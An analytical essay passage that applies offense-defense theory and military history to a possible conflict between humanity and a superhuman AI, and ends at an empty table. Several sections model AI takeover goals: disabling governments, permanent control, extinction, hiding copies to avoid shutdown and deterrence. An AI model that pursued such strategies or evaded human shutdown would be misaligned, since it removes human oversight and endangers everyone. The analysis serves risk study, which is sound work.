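Suppose the system has 100 flaws, the defender fixes every flaw it finds, and the attacker needs one zero day on average.

| Defender's effort (D) | Effort the attacker needs | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
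| 10 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 99 | 100 | 1.01 |
| More than 99 | No amount is enough | No finite value |

The cost ratio falls by a factor of 25 and then climbs back to where it started, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call OD-scaling, short for offensive-then-defensive. In the first half of the search, the defender's work is nearly wasted, because finding 50 flaws raises the attacker's cost only from 1 to 2. The security researcher Eric Rescorla had argued in 2005 that defenders gain little from looking for flaws, because attackers are unlikely to find the same ones, and the model supports his argument at low levels of effort. Near the end of the search, however, going from 90 flaws to 99 takes the defender only a tenth more work and multiplies the attacker's cost by ten.

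Once the defender finds more than 99 of the 100 flaws on average, even an attacker who knows all 100 can expect to have less than one that the defender has missed. The defender has then reached saturation, meaning it has covered the routes of attack so fully that the attacker gains nothing by spending more. No value of A is sufficient, so the cost ratio has no finite value. An attacker with a thousand times the defender's budget is no better off than one with twice the defender's budget, since both know every flaw.

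A vast spending advantage also shortens the stage in which growth in both budgets hurts the defender. If the two sides have equal budgets, the attacker can expect 9 zero days when each spends 10, 25 when each spends 50, and 9 again when each spends 90, so growth first hurts the defender and then helps it. If the attacker spends 1,000 times as much as the defender, it knows all 100 flaws by the time the defender has spent a tenth of a unit. After that, each flaw the defender fixes leaves the attacker with one fewer.

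The attacker needs only one zero day, so reducing its stock from 90 to 2 may limit the damage but doesn't keep it out. Almost all the benefit comes from fixing the last few flaws. A defender who expects such a rich attacker and can't get close to fixing them all might do better to spend the money on something else, such as limiting what an intruder can reach.

The threshold of 99 also depends on the attacker's goal. At D = 99.9, the expected number of zero days is 0.1, so an attacker satisfied with roughly a one-in-ten chance of having a way in can still buy that chance.

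Garfinkel and Dafoe tested some of the model's assumptions in an appendix. The pattern still holds if each extra unit of effort finds fewer flaws than the one before. The defender benefits if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized automated tools might have this effect. That seems right when both sides use similar tools, but a superhuman attacker would probably use a better one. The defender most needs to know about the flaws that only the better tool can find.

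### Closing a border

Garfinkel and Dafoe also model a ground invasion. The border has N points where the attacker might break through. Each side can usefully pack at most M units of force into one point, because crowded soldiers and vehicles block each other's movement, endanger each other and make a good target for artillery. The attacker needs more than B times the defender's force at a point to break through there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. The attacker fills as many points as it can.

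Suppose a border has 10 points, with a cap of 1 unit per point and a 2:1 breakthrough rule. If the defender spreads 1 unit evenly, each point has 0.1, and an attacker that sends a full unit to one point loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. To get one whole unit across the border, the attacker needs 1 unit at one point and 0.4 at a second, so the cost ratio is 1.4. With 2.5 defending units, the attacker needs 2 and the ratio falls to 0.8. With 4.5, only a tenth of a unit gets through at each point, so the attacker has to send a full unit to all 10 points, and the ratio is 2.2.

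At D = 5, the defender has half a unit at each point. The attacker needs more than one unit to break through at a point, but only one fits, so no army can break through, however large it is. If the attacker had 5,000 units, 4,990 of them would be waiting behind the front.

Garfinkel and Dafoe use the Normandy landings of 1944 to illustrate the model. The Allies ran a long disinformation campaign to hide where they would land, which forced the Germans to spread their troops over many plausible sites. The Allies could then outnumber them at the beaches they chose. But the Allies seem to have been approaching the limit on how many troops they could usefully land on each beach, and congestion was a particular problem at Sword Beach. If both sides had had much larger forces, the Germans might have been able to defend every plausible site comfortably, while the Allies could not have fitted many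 more men onto the same beaches.

In a real war, the defender would also move reinforcements toward a breakthrough, and losses would follow a more complicated rule. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that reasonable changes of this kind did not change the basic mechanism. Biddle and colleagues' far more detailed model of ground combat, which has several dozen parameters, produces the same pattern. These results concern armies of people and vehicles, which take up space.

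### Missiles, and when saturation is possible

Missile defense behaves differently. Suppose A missiles attack a warship, and the ship fires D interceptors, divided evenly among them. Each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target, and each missile that survives has a probability Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If both arsenals grow by the same factor, D/A stays the same, but the expected number of hits grows by that factor. Proportional growth therefore always helps the attacker.

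The cost ratio shows the same trend. Let P be one half and Q be 1, and suppose the attacker wants one hit on average. Against 8 interceptors it needs 4 missiles, because each missile faces two interceptors and has a one-in-four chance of surviving both. Against 24 interceptors it needs 8 missiles, and against 64 it needs 16. The ratio of missiles to interceptors falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4. Against 10,240 interceptors, the attacker needs 1,024 missiles and the ratio is 1/10. Adding interceptors always makes the attack more expensive, but each one adds less to the attacker's cost than the one before, and no number of them makes the attack impossible.

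The formula would stop applying if the ship could fill every path to it with interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, because the interceptors would obstruct and destroy one another. A ship can also carry only a limited number of them.

They give four conditions that are together enough to produce OD-scaling:

- Local defense superiority: where the defender has covered a route of attack as fully as possible, an attack there achieves almost nothing.
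- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can cover every route this fully.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker can cover at least one route much better than the defender does, and gains something by it.
- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole fails if it fails on every route, and achieves something if it succeeds on any one of them.

Gap exploitation explains why the attacker benefits at first. The other three conditions eventually make the attack infeasible, so they are the ones that matter to a defender facing an attacker with unlimited money. Missile defense meets the first and last conditions but probably fails the second. Garfinkel and Dafoe think a defending drone swarm has a better chance than a battery of interceptors, because drones can hover in a fixed region, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn.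 They call saturation by drones plausible but far from certain.

The AI researcher Richard Socher is more optimistic. His essay *AI Safety Paradox* applies the idea of saturation to biology and computer security, and argues that superintelligence will help defenders. A system has a large but finite number of routes of attack. Much of the cost of closing each one is for intelligence, which is getting cheaper. Once closing a route is cheap enough, the defender can afford to close them all.

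The essay cites an AI agent's estimate that only about 40,000 viable viruses could attack the human body. At $1 million per vaccine, a budget of $1 billion would cover 1,000 of them. At $25,000 per vaccine, it would cover all 40,000, and the attacker's budget would no longer matter. But much of a vaccine's cost has little to do with intelligence, because somebody has to manufacture it. People also have to agree to be vaccinated, and they might not accept 40,000 vaccines.

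Socher concedes that his argument fails if attackers can reduce their costs massively and defenders can't, or if the number of routes is infinite. A superhuman attacker nearly fits the first exception, so his argument is much stronger if everyone has access to similar AI than if a hostile AI is far ahead.

### When the attacker can change the limits

Saturation would greatly help a poor defender, because it makes the attacker's wealth irrelevant. But the models that produce it have only one round, no new flaws and fixed limits, and a superhuman attacker could get around each of these restrictions.

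Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that extra rounds would not usually change the pattern, though they hadn't explored the question in depth. If the system never changes, extra rounds help the defender. A defender who finds 50 of the 100 flaws each month will have found them all after two months, if its effort accumulates, and only has to survive until then. If a new system with 100 new flaws replaces the old one every month, extra rounds help the attacker. Even if the defender finds 99.9 percent of the flaws each time, the attacker has about a 10 percent chance of getting in each month and a 72 percent chance of getting in at least once in a year. This assumes that the months are independent and that a failed attempt doesn't lead the defender to the attacker.

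Real systems are somewhere in between. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that new features, supplier changes and new employees create openings, and that even a bug fix can introduce a flaw. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) model a system where flaws keep arriving. The backlog of unpatched flaws in their model grows without limit if flaws arrive at least as fast as the defender can patch them.

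A defender who keeps up with new flaws must also fix each one quickly. If ten appear each month and each stays open for three days, on average one is open at any given moment. To keep that average below one, the defender must find and fix a typical flaw in under three days, indefinitely. Saturation therefore depends on speed as much as money, and extra spending doesn't always bring it closer. In the model from *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a defender that deploys more AI also gives the attacker more to degrade, so its initial advantage can erode as it spends.

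The fixed limits may be the weakest assumption. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish between technology that increases what the two sides invest and technology that changes the contest success function itself. A thousandfold spending advantage would be useless at a closed border if the attacker could only buy more soldiers, but the attacker can also pay for research that might change the function.

No army could break through the border with 10 points and 5 defending units, but any one of three changes would let an army of 2 get one unit across. The attacker might find a way to cross at 10 more places, perhaps by air or under the sea, which would leave the defender with only a quarter of a unit at each point and let half of each attacking unit through. It might invent a weapon that cancels the advantage of fighting from cover, so that it no longer has to outnumber the defender 2:1 and any larger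 force breaks through. Or it might learn to pack 2 units into a point instead of 1, for example with small machines that coordinate closely enough to stay out of each other's way. In each case the cost ratio goes from having no finite value to 0.4.

The defender can close the border again in all three cases by doubling its army to 10. But if the attacker can pack in 3 units while the defender is still limited to 1, no defending army is large enough to reach saturation, because local defense superiority has failed.

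The software model is just as fragile. If the defender has found all 100 flaws and 10 new ones appear, the attacker can expect a zero day after 11 units of effort. The attacker might not have to wait for the defender to make a mistake, since it could plant flaws in software the defender uses or persuade an employee to let it in.

The cost ratio should include research. Suppose the attacker spends the equivalent of 500 units of force developing the weapon that cancels the advantage of cover, and then needs an army of 2. It spends 502 in total and the defender spends 5, so the ratio is about 100. An attacker with 1,000 times the defender's budget can afford this, but one with 50 times the budget can't. So great wealth does matter at a closed border, as long as the attacker has time to spend it on something other than a bigger army. If the defender learns about the weapon before the attack and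 can raise 5 more units in time, the attacker will have spent 500 on research and still be unable to cross.

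## What counts as success, and what the attacker is willing to lose

Y can't be calculated until someone specifies what the attacker is trying to do and how much it is willing to lose, even if all of its spending, including research, has been counted. Glaser and Kaufmann say an analyst has to fix both before measuring anything. Against the same $1 million of defenses, Y might be $3 million for an attacker that wants a border province and $20 million for one that wants the whole country. It would be higher still if the second attacker also refused to lose more than a few soldiers.

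### The attacker's goal

Glaser and Kaufmann distinguish between taking a limited piece of territory and conquering an entire state. Conquest usually costs more, but not always more relative to the cost of the defenses. For example, Countryland faced a lower cost ratio for taking all of Nationplace than for taking half of it.

A superhuman attacker could have goals that no state has seriously pursued. Three that people often conflate are disabling a government, controlling humanity permanently, and killing everyone.

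Disabling a government is probably the goal that takes the fewest resources. The AI would have to stop a few thousand officials from giving orders, or stop anyone from receiving them, only for as long as it needed. Lines of succession and backup communications increase the resources needed. But disabling a government also achieves the least, because other governments would remain, and an AI would probably want it only as a step toward something else.

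Permanent control costs more because it has no end date. If the takeover costs $100 billion and keeping control costs $10 billion a year, then after ten years the AI has spent as much on keeping control as on the takeover. How much it must spend depends on what it wants from people. Making 8 billion people work and obey would be expensive. If the AI doesn't need their labor, it could let them do as they like and only keep them away from chip factories, weapons and laboratories.

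An attacker that kills everyone doesn't have to govern anyone, but killing the last survivors takes a lot of resources. Suppose each wave of attacks kills 90 percent of the people still alive. One wave would leave 800 million, roughly the world's population in 1750. Ten waves would bring the expected number of survivors below one, but the later ones would probably work less well, since the people left would be the most isolated and best hidden. An AI that only wants to be safe from humans could stop long before the tenth. So extinction has a higher cost ratio than the collapse of civilization, but it isn't clear whether its ratio is higher than that of permanent control. Extinction probably takes more resources than control if the AI has to hunt people down, but it could take fewer than guarding 8 billion people forever if a single weapon reaches everyone at once.

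Past wars provide almost no evidence about this last goal, killing everyone. Maxwell Tabarrok argued that the offense-defense balance rarely changes, partly because death rates in war show no long-run trend. Cullen O'Keefe, who works on AI law and policy, replied in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that deaths are a poor measure of the balance. Wars should be more frequent when offense has the advantage but longer when defense does, and the First World War killed so many people partly because neither side could break through. But deaths do measure success for an attacker that wants everyone dead, and O'Keefe notes that the worst conflicts so far have killed barely more than 1 percent of humanity.

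### The losses it will accept

Glaser and Kaufmann's second setting is the cost of fighting, which they illustrate by comparing blitzkrieg with attrition. In a blitzkrieg, armored columns break through a narrow part of the front and drive deep into the rear, so the defending army collapses without many large battles. In a war of attrition, the two sides destroy each other's forces until one runs out. A state that will attack only if it can win by blitzkrieg needs a much larger advantage, or much better luck, than one willing to accept the heavy casualties of attrition.

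Lanchester's equations, the combat model in which the stronger force always wins, give an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the defenders fight from cover, and each of their units destroys enemies nine times as fast as an attacking unit does. In the version of the model for aimed fire, an attacker that starts with A against a defender with D has √(A² − 9D²) left when the defenders are gone. It therefore needs three times the defender's force just to win, and it loses everything in the process. A larger force finishes sooner and loses less. If the defender has spent $1 million and the attacker will accept losses of at most L million dollars, with L no greater than 3, then in millions of dollars

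Y = (9 + L²) / (2L)

| Losses the attacker will accept | Spending it needs (Y) | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $3 million | 3 |
| $1 million | $5 million | 5 |
| $500,000 | $9.25 million | 9.25 |
| $100,000 | $45.05 million | 45 |

The defenses are identical in every row. The attacker that doesn't mind losing its whole force needs a fifteenth of what the most cautious one needs, but the ratio never goes below 3. An attacker that is indifferent to losses can skip the extra spending that would limit them, but it still has to spend enough to win.

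An AI fighting with machines would have no casualties in the usual sense. It could copy the software that ran a destroyed drone, so it would lose only the price of the hardware. It would not have to answer to grieving families or voters. This suggests that the top row of the table applies.

That is only true of an AI that can survive losing a battle. One that is hiding on a few stolen servers might be more cautious than any democracy, because a single failed attack could reveal it to the people trying to shut it down. Early on, the AI might wait until it was nearly certain to win without being noticed, which would put it near the bottom of the table. Once it had its own factories and power plants, it could accept losses, and the ratio would fall even if the defenses stayed the same.

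### Retaliation

Because of nuclear weapons, theorists had to reconsider what counts as a successful attack. Neither superpower in the Cold War could stop the other's missiles, so by the ordinary measure offense had an overwhelming advantage. Glaser and Kaufmann ask instead what it would cost a state to escape assured destruction, meaning its opponent's ability to destroy it even after suffering a first strike. Hiding missiles in submarines is much cheaper than finding them all, so by this measure nuclear weapons strongly favor defense.

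The defender's advantage depends on how much the attacker minds being hit. Suppose a defender has 200 hidden missiles that cost $100 million each, and the attacker must spend $500 million to find and destroy each one. An attacker that refuses to let any missile land has to spend $100 billion against the defender's $20 billion, a ratio of 5. If it can tolerate ten hits, it spends $95 billion and the ratio is 4.75. If it doesn't mind being hit by all 200, it can ignore the missiles, and the defender's $20 billion buys no protection.

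A threat can work on a superhuman AI even if the AI doesn't fear death. Almost anything it might want to do requires computers and electricity, so it has a reason to protect them. If it depends on a dozen large data centers and one chip factory, it has a lot to lose, and humans could in principle deter it. It has much less to lose from any strike humans could carry out if it has copies in places nobody knows about.

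For the threat of retaliation to work, the AI must also be better off if it holds back. If humans intend to shut it down as soon as they can, threatening to destroy it gives it no reason to wait. Humans would also find it hard to retaliate against targets they need themselves. Bombing the power grid would hurt hospitals and water supplies as well as the AI. If the attack kills the people who would have given the order, only hidden crews or automatic systems could retaliate, and the AI might have dealt with those first.

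### Weapons that hurt only one side

States also hold back because their own weapons can hurt them, as Stateground did with its contagious weapons. Tabarrok argued more broadly that an attacker that invents a dangerous weapon will soon have to defend itself against it, because rivals will copy it. The attacker therefore has a strong incentive to look for a defense, which helps keep the balance stable in the long run.

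O'Keefe accepts that this may describe conflicts between humans, but doubts that it applies to an AI. Humans have weaknesses that an AI doesn't share, mainly because humans have bodies. His example, which he calls crude, is an AI that makes the atmosphere unbreathable. People would have to live in sealed environments, at enormous cost, and most or all of them would die anyway. The AI would be in little danger itself, provided it no longer needed humans to maintain its equipment.

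The AI doesn't have to pay for protection against its own weapon, which lowers the ratio. Suppose a pathogen costs $1 billion to develop and the defender has spent $10 billion on public health. A state that wanted to use the pathogen might have to spend another $50 billion secretly vaccinating its own people, which would bring the attacker's cost, Y, to $51 billion and the ratio to 5.1. An AI with no people to protect would spend only the $1 billion, and the ratio would be 0.1.

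O'Keefe lists other ways an AI might avoid having to defend against its own inventions. It could keep them secret for longer than states usually manage, base them on science that humans can't easily follow, or build weapons that humans can't operate. A temporary advantage would also be enough if the AI could win before humans copied its inventions.

An AI also has weaknesses that humans don't share. It can't run without electricity, which people lived without for almost all of history. A long worldwide blackout would kill a great many people, but it could disable an AI that had no power supply of its own. This weakness would matter most early on, when the AI still runs on the public grid. It affects the other directional balance, the one for humans attacking the AI, and gives humans little protection against a pathogen that is already spreading.

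A commenter on O'Keefe's post argued that the whole discussion was irrelevant. The technology to make the planet unsuitable for human civilization already exists, the commenter wrote, and the defense so far has been to persuade people not to use it. The commenter saw little to learn about an AI from wars between humans, because the victor nearly always wants somewhere pleasant to live afterward, and suggested that humans' relationships with rainforests, buffalo, or rats might be better comparisons. Those relationships don't really fit the idea of offense and defense, and have more to do with competition for resources and how well each species adapts to a shared environment.

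O'Keefe conceded that things change dramatically if the AI doesn't need the Earth to stay habitable, and that in the extreme case conflict between species is plausibly the better model. But he thought the offense-defense balance was still relevant. If the worry is that an AI will use nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, it matters whether humans can keep it from seizing those weapons. Humans start out in charge, so they are the defenders, at least if they know that a conflict is under way. It therefore makes sense to ask how an AI might try to take control and whether people could stop it.

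The rats show where each of them is right. Humans are far richer and cleverer than rats, but the survival of rats is only weak evidence for defense, because nobody has seriously tried to kill every rat on Earth. Rats survive in cities largely because killing the last one isn't worth the money. Where people have wanted to get rid of them badly enough, they have sometimes succeeded. Conservationists declared South Georgia free of rats in 2018, after helicopters had dropped poisoned bait across the island. The attacker's cost and goal both make sense here, but X is missing, because rats don't budget for defense or change their plans when an attack is coming.

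The buffalo are a harder case for O'Keefe. Hunters nearly exterminated them in the 19th century, mostly for their hides, without having to defeat anyone. An AI that covered farmland with solar panels could likewise starve people without treating them as an enemy. The ratio can still be useful if success means taking the land, since humans would defend their farms and buffalo could not. If nothing humans could build or do affected the AI's costs, they would be in the buffalo's position, and it would be hard to say what their defense spending was for.

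### When the stronger side loses

Wars between very unequal human opponents are the closest thing to a test of whether outspending the defender is enough to win. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, Mack (1975) studied conflicts after the Second World War, including those in Indochina, Indonesia, Algeria and Cyprus, in which local forces got what they wanted from industrial powers. France had ruled Indochina for more than 60 years with a locally based army of about 15,000, but by 1954 it had nearly 200,000 troops there and was losing. The United States later sent half a million troops and, like France, withdrew.

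Mack, a political scientist, called a conflict asymmetric if only one side could invade and occupy the other's homeland. He set no numerical threshold and calculated no win rate, because he thought there were too few such wars for statistics.

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, used a broader definition of asymmetric war and found 197 between 1800 and 1998. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, halved the stronger side's product to allow for its commitments elsewhere, and counted a war as asymmetric if the result was still at least five times the weaker side's product. The weaker side won nearly 30 percent of these wars. Its success rate rose from about one in eight in wars that began before 1850 to slightly more than half in those that began in 1950 or later.

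These opponents were less unequal than they sound, because multiplying population by armed forces exaggerates the gap. A country with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its enemy qualifies. The Vietnam War scores 53:1, but the United States had about ten times as many people and soldiers as North Vietnam. The measure leaves out money and technology, where the American lead was much larger. Arreguín-Toft doesn't report how the win rate changes as the gap widens, so his results can't be extended to a 1,000:1 advantage.

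He also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side. That overstates how often the weak win, although a stalemate is enough for a defender that only wants to survive. In some of the wars, the weaker side was the attacker.

Mack attributes the upsets to resolve. The weaker side is fighting for survival, so its war is total. The stronger side's survival is not at stake, so its government and people weigh the war against everything else they want. American troops in Vietnam never exceeded a quarter of one percent of the US population. As losses mount, opposition grows at home until the government has to pull out, sometimes while it is winning. France crushed the rebels in the Battle of Algiers in 1957, partly through torture, and the outcry at home helped end French rule within four years.

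Arreguín-Toft thinks resolve explains too little, because strong states often care a great deal about small wars and because it can't explain why the weak have been winning more often. He explains the outcomes by strategy instead. A direct approach aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one aims to break the enemy's will, as in guerrilla warfare or attacks on civilians. The stronger side won 76 percent of wars in which both sides chose the same approach, but the weaker side won 63 percent of those in which they chose opposite approaches. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average against 2.7, which gave opposition at home more time to build.

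The difference is large, but his appendix shows that it accounts for only a minority of the upsets. The stronger side failed in 50 of the wars for which he could identify both sides' strategies, and in 36 of those 50 the two sides used the same approach. Some of the 36 are stalemates, such as the Korean War. Others, such as Japan's defeat of Russia in 1905, are conventional victories that may owe more to skill, the factor Biddle stressed.

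Patricia Sullivan, another political scientist, put more weight on the stronger side's goal. In *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007), she argued that the effects of strength and resolve depend on that goal, and that strong states are more likely to underestimate the cost when they need the other side to comply. The study covered all 122 wars and interventions since 1945 in which a major power fought a weaker opponent, according to the University of Georgia's *power play*. Her model gave the Soviet Union a 7 percent chance of success in Afghanistan, and the United States a 93 percent chance in the 1991 Gulf War.

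The Scholars Strategy Network profile *Patricia L. Sullivan* summarizes a related article on interventions by major powers. When a major power could get what it wanted by brute force, it succeeded 75 percent of the time, in an average of 15 months. When it needed the target's compliance, it succeeded less than half the time, and the intervention lasted 36 months on average. An AI could destroy a government or kill everyone by brute force, but it would need compliance to make people obey.

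### Which explanations apply to an AI

Resolve probably would not help humans much against a superhuman AI. The AI has no electorate, and if humans could shut it down, its survival would be at stake in a way that France's never was in Algeria. A closer human parallel is Mack's example of European settlers who broke away from their home country, as in Rhodesia, and would lose everything if they lost the war. He expected them to be more formidable than the far more powerful home country because they would accept almost no limits on the use of force.

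Something like domestic opposition could still arise while the AI depended on people. Workers who ran its power plants, or officials who had agreed to help it, might refuse to continue once they saw what it was doing. The AI could remove this obstacle by replacing the workers with machines. It might also decide that a particular goal wasn't worth the resources, as people do when they don't try to kill every rat. Neither is much like a protest movement that grows as a war continues.

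Delay helped the weaker side in many of these wars, but it could hurt humans. Henry Kissinger, whom Mack quotes, wrote that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose." That is true if the stronger side eventually gives up. An AI that doubles its resources every month has no reason to give up, because each month of stalemate leaves the defenders further behind.

A more basic problem with guerrilla warfare, Arreguín-Toft points out, is that it relies on the enemy's restraint, because it leaves families, farms and towns in the enemy's hands. In 1900 the Boer commanders in South Africa were closely divided over whether to keep fighting, and their faith in British civility tipped the decision toward fighting on. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British concentration camps. In Vietnam, Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, concluded in 1967 that the North might have a breaking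 point but that reaching it would mean virtual genocide. The United States had the weapons to go that far and chose not to. North Vietnam's cost ratio was high for an attacker with American goals and limits, but could have been much lower for one that wanted the population dead.

Arreguín-Toft found that brutality toward civilians often works militarily but backfires when the aim is long-term political control, because it stiffens resistance and can bring in outside powers. An AI that wanted to govern people might have the same problem, but one that wanted to get rid of them would not. If it were fighting all of humanity, only other AIs could intervene from outside.

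Hiding depends less on politics, since people who are spread out and hard to find take more resources to kill, however the attacker feels about them. But an attacker can destroy hiding places. From 1830, the Murids of the Caucasus held off the Russian empire by ambushing its columns and vanishing into the beech forests of Chechnya. The Russians eventually cut down nearly all of the region's forest and destroyed the mountain strongholds with heavy artillery. By 1859 resistance was collapsing. An AI that didn't need a habitable planet would have even less reason than the Russians did to spare the forests.

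## When the attacker is far more skilled

A side with few resources can also win by fighting better. Glaser and Kaufmann keep differences in skill out of the cost ratio by assuming that both sides make the best choices open to them. Under this optimality assumption, Y is the cost of the cheapest attack that would let a highly skilled attacker win, and X is what a highly skilled defender has spent on the best defense available for that amount.

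Germany's record in the Second World War shows why the assumption is useful. In 1940 Germany beat France in six weeks, with fewer tanks than its opponents. It sent its main attack through the Ardennes forest, where the French line was weak, while the best Allied troops were moving into Belgium. From 1943 to 1945 German units were still very good, but they lost to enemies with far greater resources. Someone who judged the balance by results alone might conclude that offense had the advantage in both periods.

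Suppose instead that the balance was 2 throughout. In 1940 the two sides had roughly equal resources, so Germany needed to be more than twice as skilled to win, and its plan and France's mistakes probably gave it that advantage for six weeks. If German units were 1.2 times as effective as Allied ones in 1944, the Allies needed 2.4 times Germany's resources to win, and they had more than that. A constant balance is therefore consistent with Germany winning in 1940 through skill and the Allies winning in 1944 through greater resources.

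The assumption also suits a government that is planning its defenses, since it can't count on the enemy's generals to blunder.

Jonathan Shimshoni, in *Technology, Military Advantage, and World War I* (1991), objected that armies create advantage in war, a process he called military entrepreneurship. A good general staff studies a particular opponent, then combines weapons, doctrine and war plans to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. On this view, a clever strategy can shift the balance, and there is little point in asking what the balance would be without it.

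Glaser and Kaufmann can reply that both sides can innovate. If France studies Germany as carefully as Germany studies France, their efforts roughly offset each other, and any remaining advantage is a difference in skill. This reply works well when the advantage shifts back and forth between states, but less well when an AI out-invents its opponents every time, because its advantage would be as permanent a feature of the conflict as geography.

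The phrase "the best choices open to them" is also ambiguous when the attacker is superhuman. If it means the best choices a human staff could find, the attacker exceeds the definition's standard. If it means the best choices that exist, the attacker may come close to that standard, but the human defenders fall far short of it. The gap between the two sides is the same on either reading.

### Three ways to record a skill advantage

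Suppose a defender has spent all of its $100 million on defense. An equally skilled attacker would need $300 million to win. A superhuman AI has only $10 million, but it gets 50 times as much out of each dollar, so it needs $6 million. An analyst could record this in three ways.

| Where the analyst records skill | Cost ratio | Attacker's power | Skill | Power × skill / cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
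| Outside the ratio | 300 / 100 = 3 | 0.1 | 50 | 1.67 |
| As better technology, inside the ratio | 6 / 100 = 0.06 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| In the unit of investment | 300 / 100 = 3 | 5 | 1 | 1.67 |

The last column is above 1 in every row, so the attacker wins. The three methods do the same accounting in different ways, so they must agree on the result. They differ in what the ratio can be used for.

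Glaser and Kaufmann themselves leave skill out of the balance. The ratio then stays at 3, so an analyst can compare this defense with others and see how well it would do against ordinary attackers. But the analyst can no longer use the ratio to predict who wins, because the attacker wins even though power divided by the balance is only 0.03.

The second method treats the AI's advantage as a technology that only one side has. The standard example is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. The United States could destroy a Soviet city with one bomber, and the Soviet Union had no comparable way to destroy an American city. This is easy to describe with two directional balances, a low ratio for an American attack on Soviet cities and a high one for a Soviet attack on American cities. The monopoly was less useful for bigger goals such as conquering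 the Soviet Union, for which the roughly 50 bombs the United States had in mid-1948 were far too few.

This method makes the ratio a good predictor again, but 0.06 describes only one attacker, and the defender would need another number for each of the others. The method also stretches the word "technology" to include plans. The atomic bomb was a new weapon, whereas the German plan of 1940 was a better use of weapons that both sides had. An analyst who counts plans as technology has given up the optimality assumption. With an AI, it may be hard to separate plans from weapons, since a program that breaks into a power grid is both.

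In the third method, the analyst counts investment in units of capability. Let one unit be what a competent human organization can do with $1 million. The AI's $6 million then counts as 300 units and the defender's $100 million as 100, so the ratio is 3 again. This time the ratio predicts the outcome, because the AI's $10 million is worth 500 units and its power is 5. But the ratio no longer has much to do with cost, and the analyst has to measure capability before the fight. If the only evidence that the AI is 50 times as good is that it won with $6 million, the analyst can't use the unit to explain why it won.

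The two methods also respond differently when the defenses change. Suppose the defender makes its defenses ten times as good against ordinary attackers, which raises the first ratio to 30. If the AI's skill is still 50, it now needs $60 million and will lose. But if the AI was never going to attack the part that the defender improved, it still needs only $6 million. Its skill is then 500, although the AI hasn't changed. The second method is better in this case because its ratio stays at 0.06, which shows that the defender wasted its money. However, it only works for someone who already knows how the AI would attack.

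### What skilled labor costs when it can be copied

All three methods need a figure for what the AI spends, which is hard to find. A government that wants 1,000 expert hackers for a year might pay them $200 million in total, or $200,000 each, and it can't get 1,000 more next month at any price because people take decades to train. Once an AI has been trained, it can be copied without further training. If the computing power for one year of expert work costs $2,000, then running 1,000 copies for a year costs $2 million.

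To predict an attack, Y should count what the AI gives up by attacking, which is mostly the other things it could do with the same computers. Y should leave out the cost of developing the AI, which might have been $5 billion, because that money is already spent and an AI that has escaped from its developer never had to pay it. If the AI has a fixed number of computers and can't get more, their time is scarcer than money, and computer-hours may be a better unit than dollars.

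Cheaper labor lowers only part of an attack's cost, because attacks also need equipment, materials and energy. Suppose $270 million of the ordinary attacker's $300 million goes to skilled labor and $30 million to equipment. If copying cuts the price of labor to a hundredth, the attack costs $32.7 million and the ratio falls from 3 to 0.33. Even free labor would only lower it to 0.3. To get below that, a highly skilled attacker would still have to pay less for equipment or find a plan that needs less of it.

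The defender might have cheap copies too. If half of its $100 million went to labor, it could now buy the same defenses for $50.5 million, and the ratio would be 0.65. Both sides got the same discount on labor, but it helped the attacker more because labor was 90 percent of the attacker's costs. Where the defender's costs are mostly labor, as in checking software for flaws, the same discount could favor defense.

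The best-known research on skill in battle gives good reason to doubt the assumption so far that skill works as a multiplier.

### Skill and technology in the Gulf War

In *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, Biddle (2001) argued that the balance depends mainly on strategic and tactical choices, which he calls force employment, rather than on technology. In a 2005 review of Biddle's book *Military Power*, Kugler wrote, a little more cautiously, that the theory gives force employment as big a role as numbers and technology.

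Biddle's most detailed evidence comes from the 1991 war over Kuwait. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) recounts how a coalition of 795,000 troops destroyed an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands and lost 240 people. That is fewer than one death per 3,000 soldiers, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Even the best published forecast of coalition casualties was too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by more than a factor of ten.

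The US Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army did, even though they mostly had tanks from the 1960s, without the thermal sights or modern armor of the Army's M1A1. This counts against the usual explanation, that the coalition had much better weapons. Biddle also points to the National Training Center in California, where Lynn-Jones imagined measuring the balance. Army units with M1A1s had fought hundreds of mock battles there against a resident opposing force with simulated Soviet-made T-72s, the best tank Iraq had, and the opposing force almost always won. Lynn-Jones would have measured very different ratios there depending on which side he asked to attack, even with the same price list.

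Skill can't explain the loss rate by itself either. The Israelis in 1967 and the British in the Falklands in 1982 also faced much less skilled opponents, but they lost soldiers at ten or more times the coalition's rate. Biddle argues that skill and technology multiplied each other's effects. New weapons let the coalition punish mistakes much more severely than before, and the Iraqis made many.

The Battle of 73 Easting shows how this worked. American armored troops came out of a sandstorm and hit a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force. The Iraqis fought back, but they lost 113 armored vehicles and destroyed one American vehicle. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, and the piles revealed their positions but did not stop shells. Their forward observers also failed to warn them. Weeks of bombing had taught the crews to leave their tanks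 and take shelter when they heard explosions, so many of the tanks were probably empty when the attack began.

The US Army and a research institute rebuilt the battle in a computer simulation and ran it again with some of the conditions changed.

| Iraqi mistakes | American disadvantages | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
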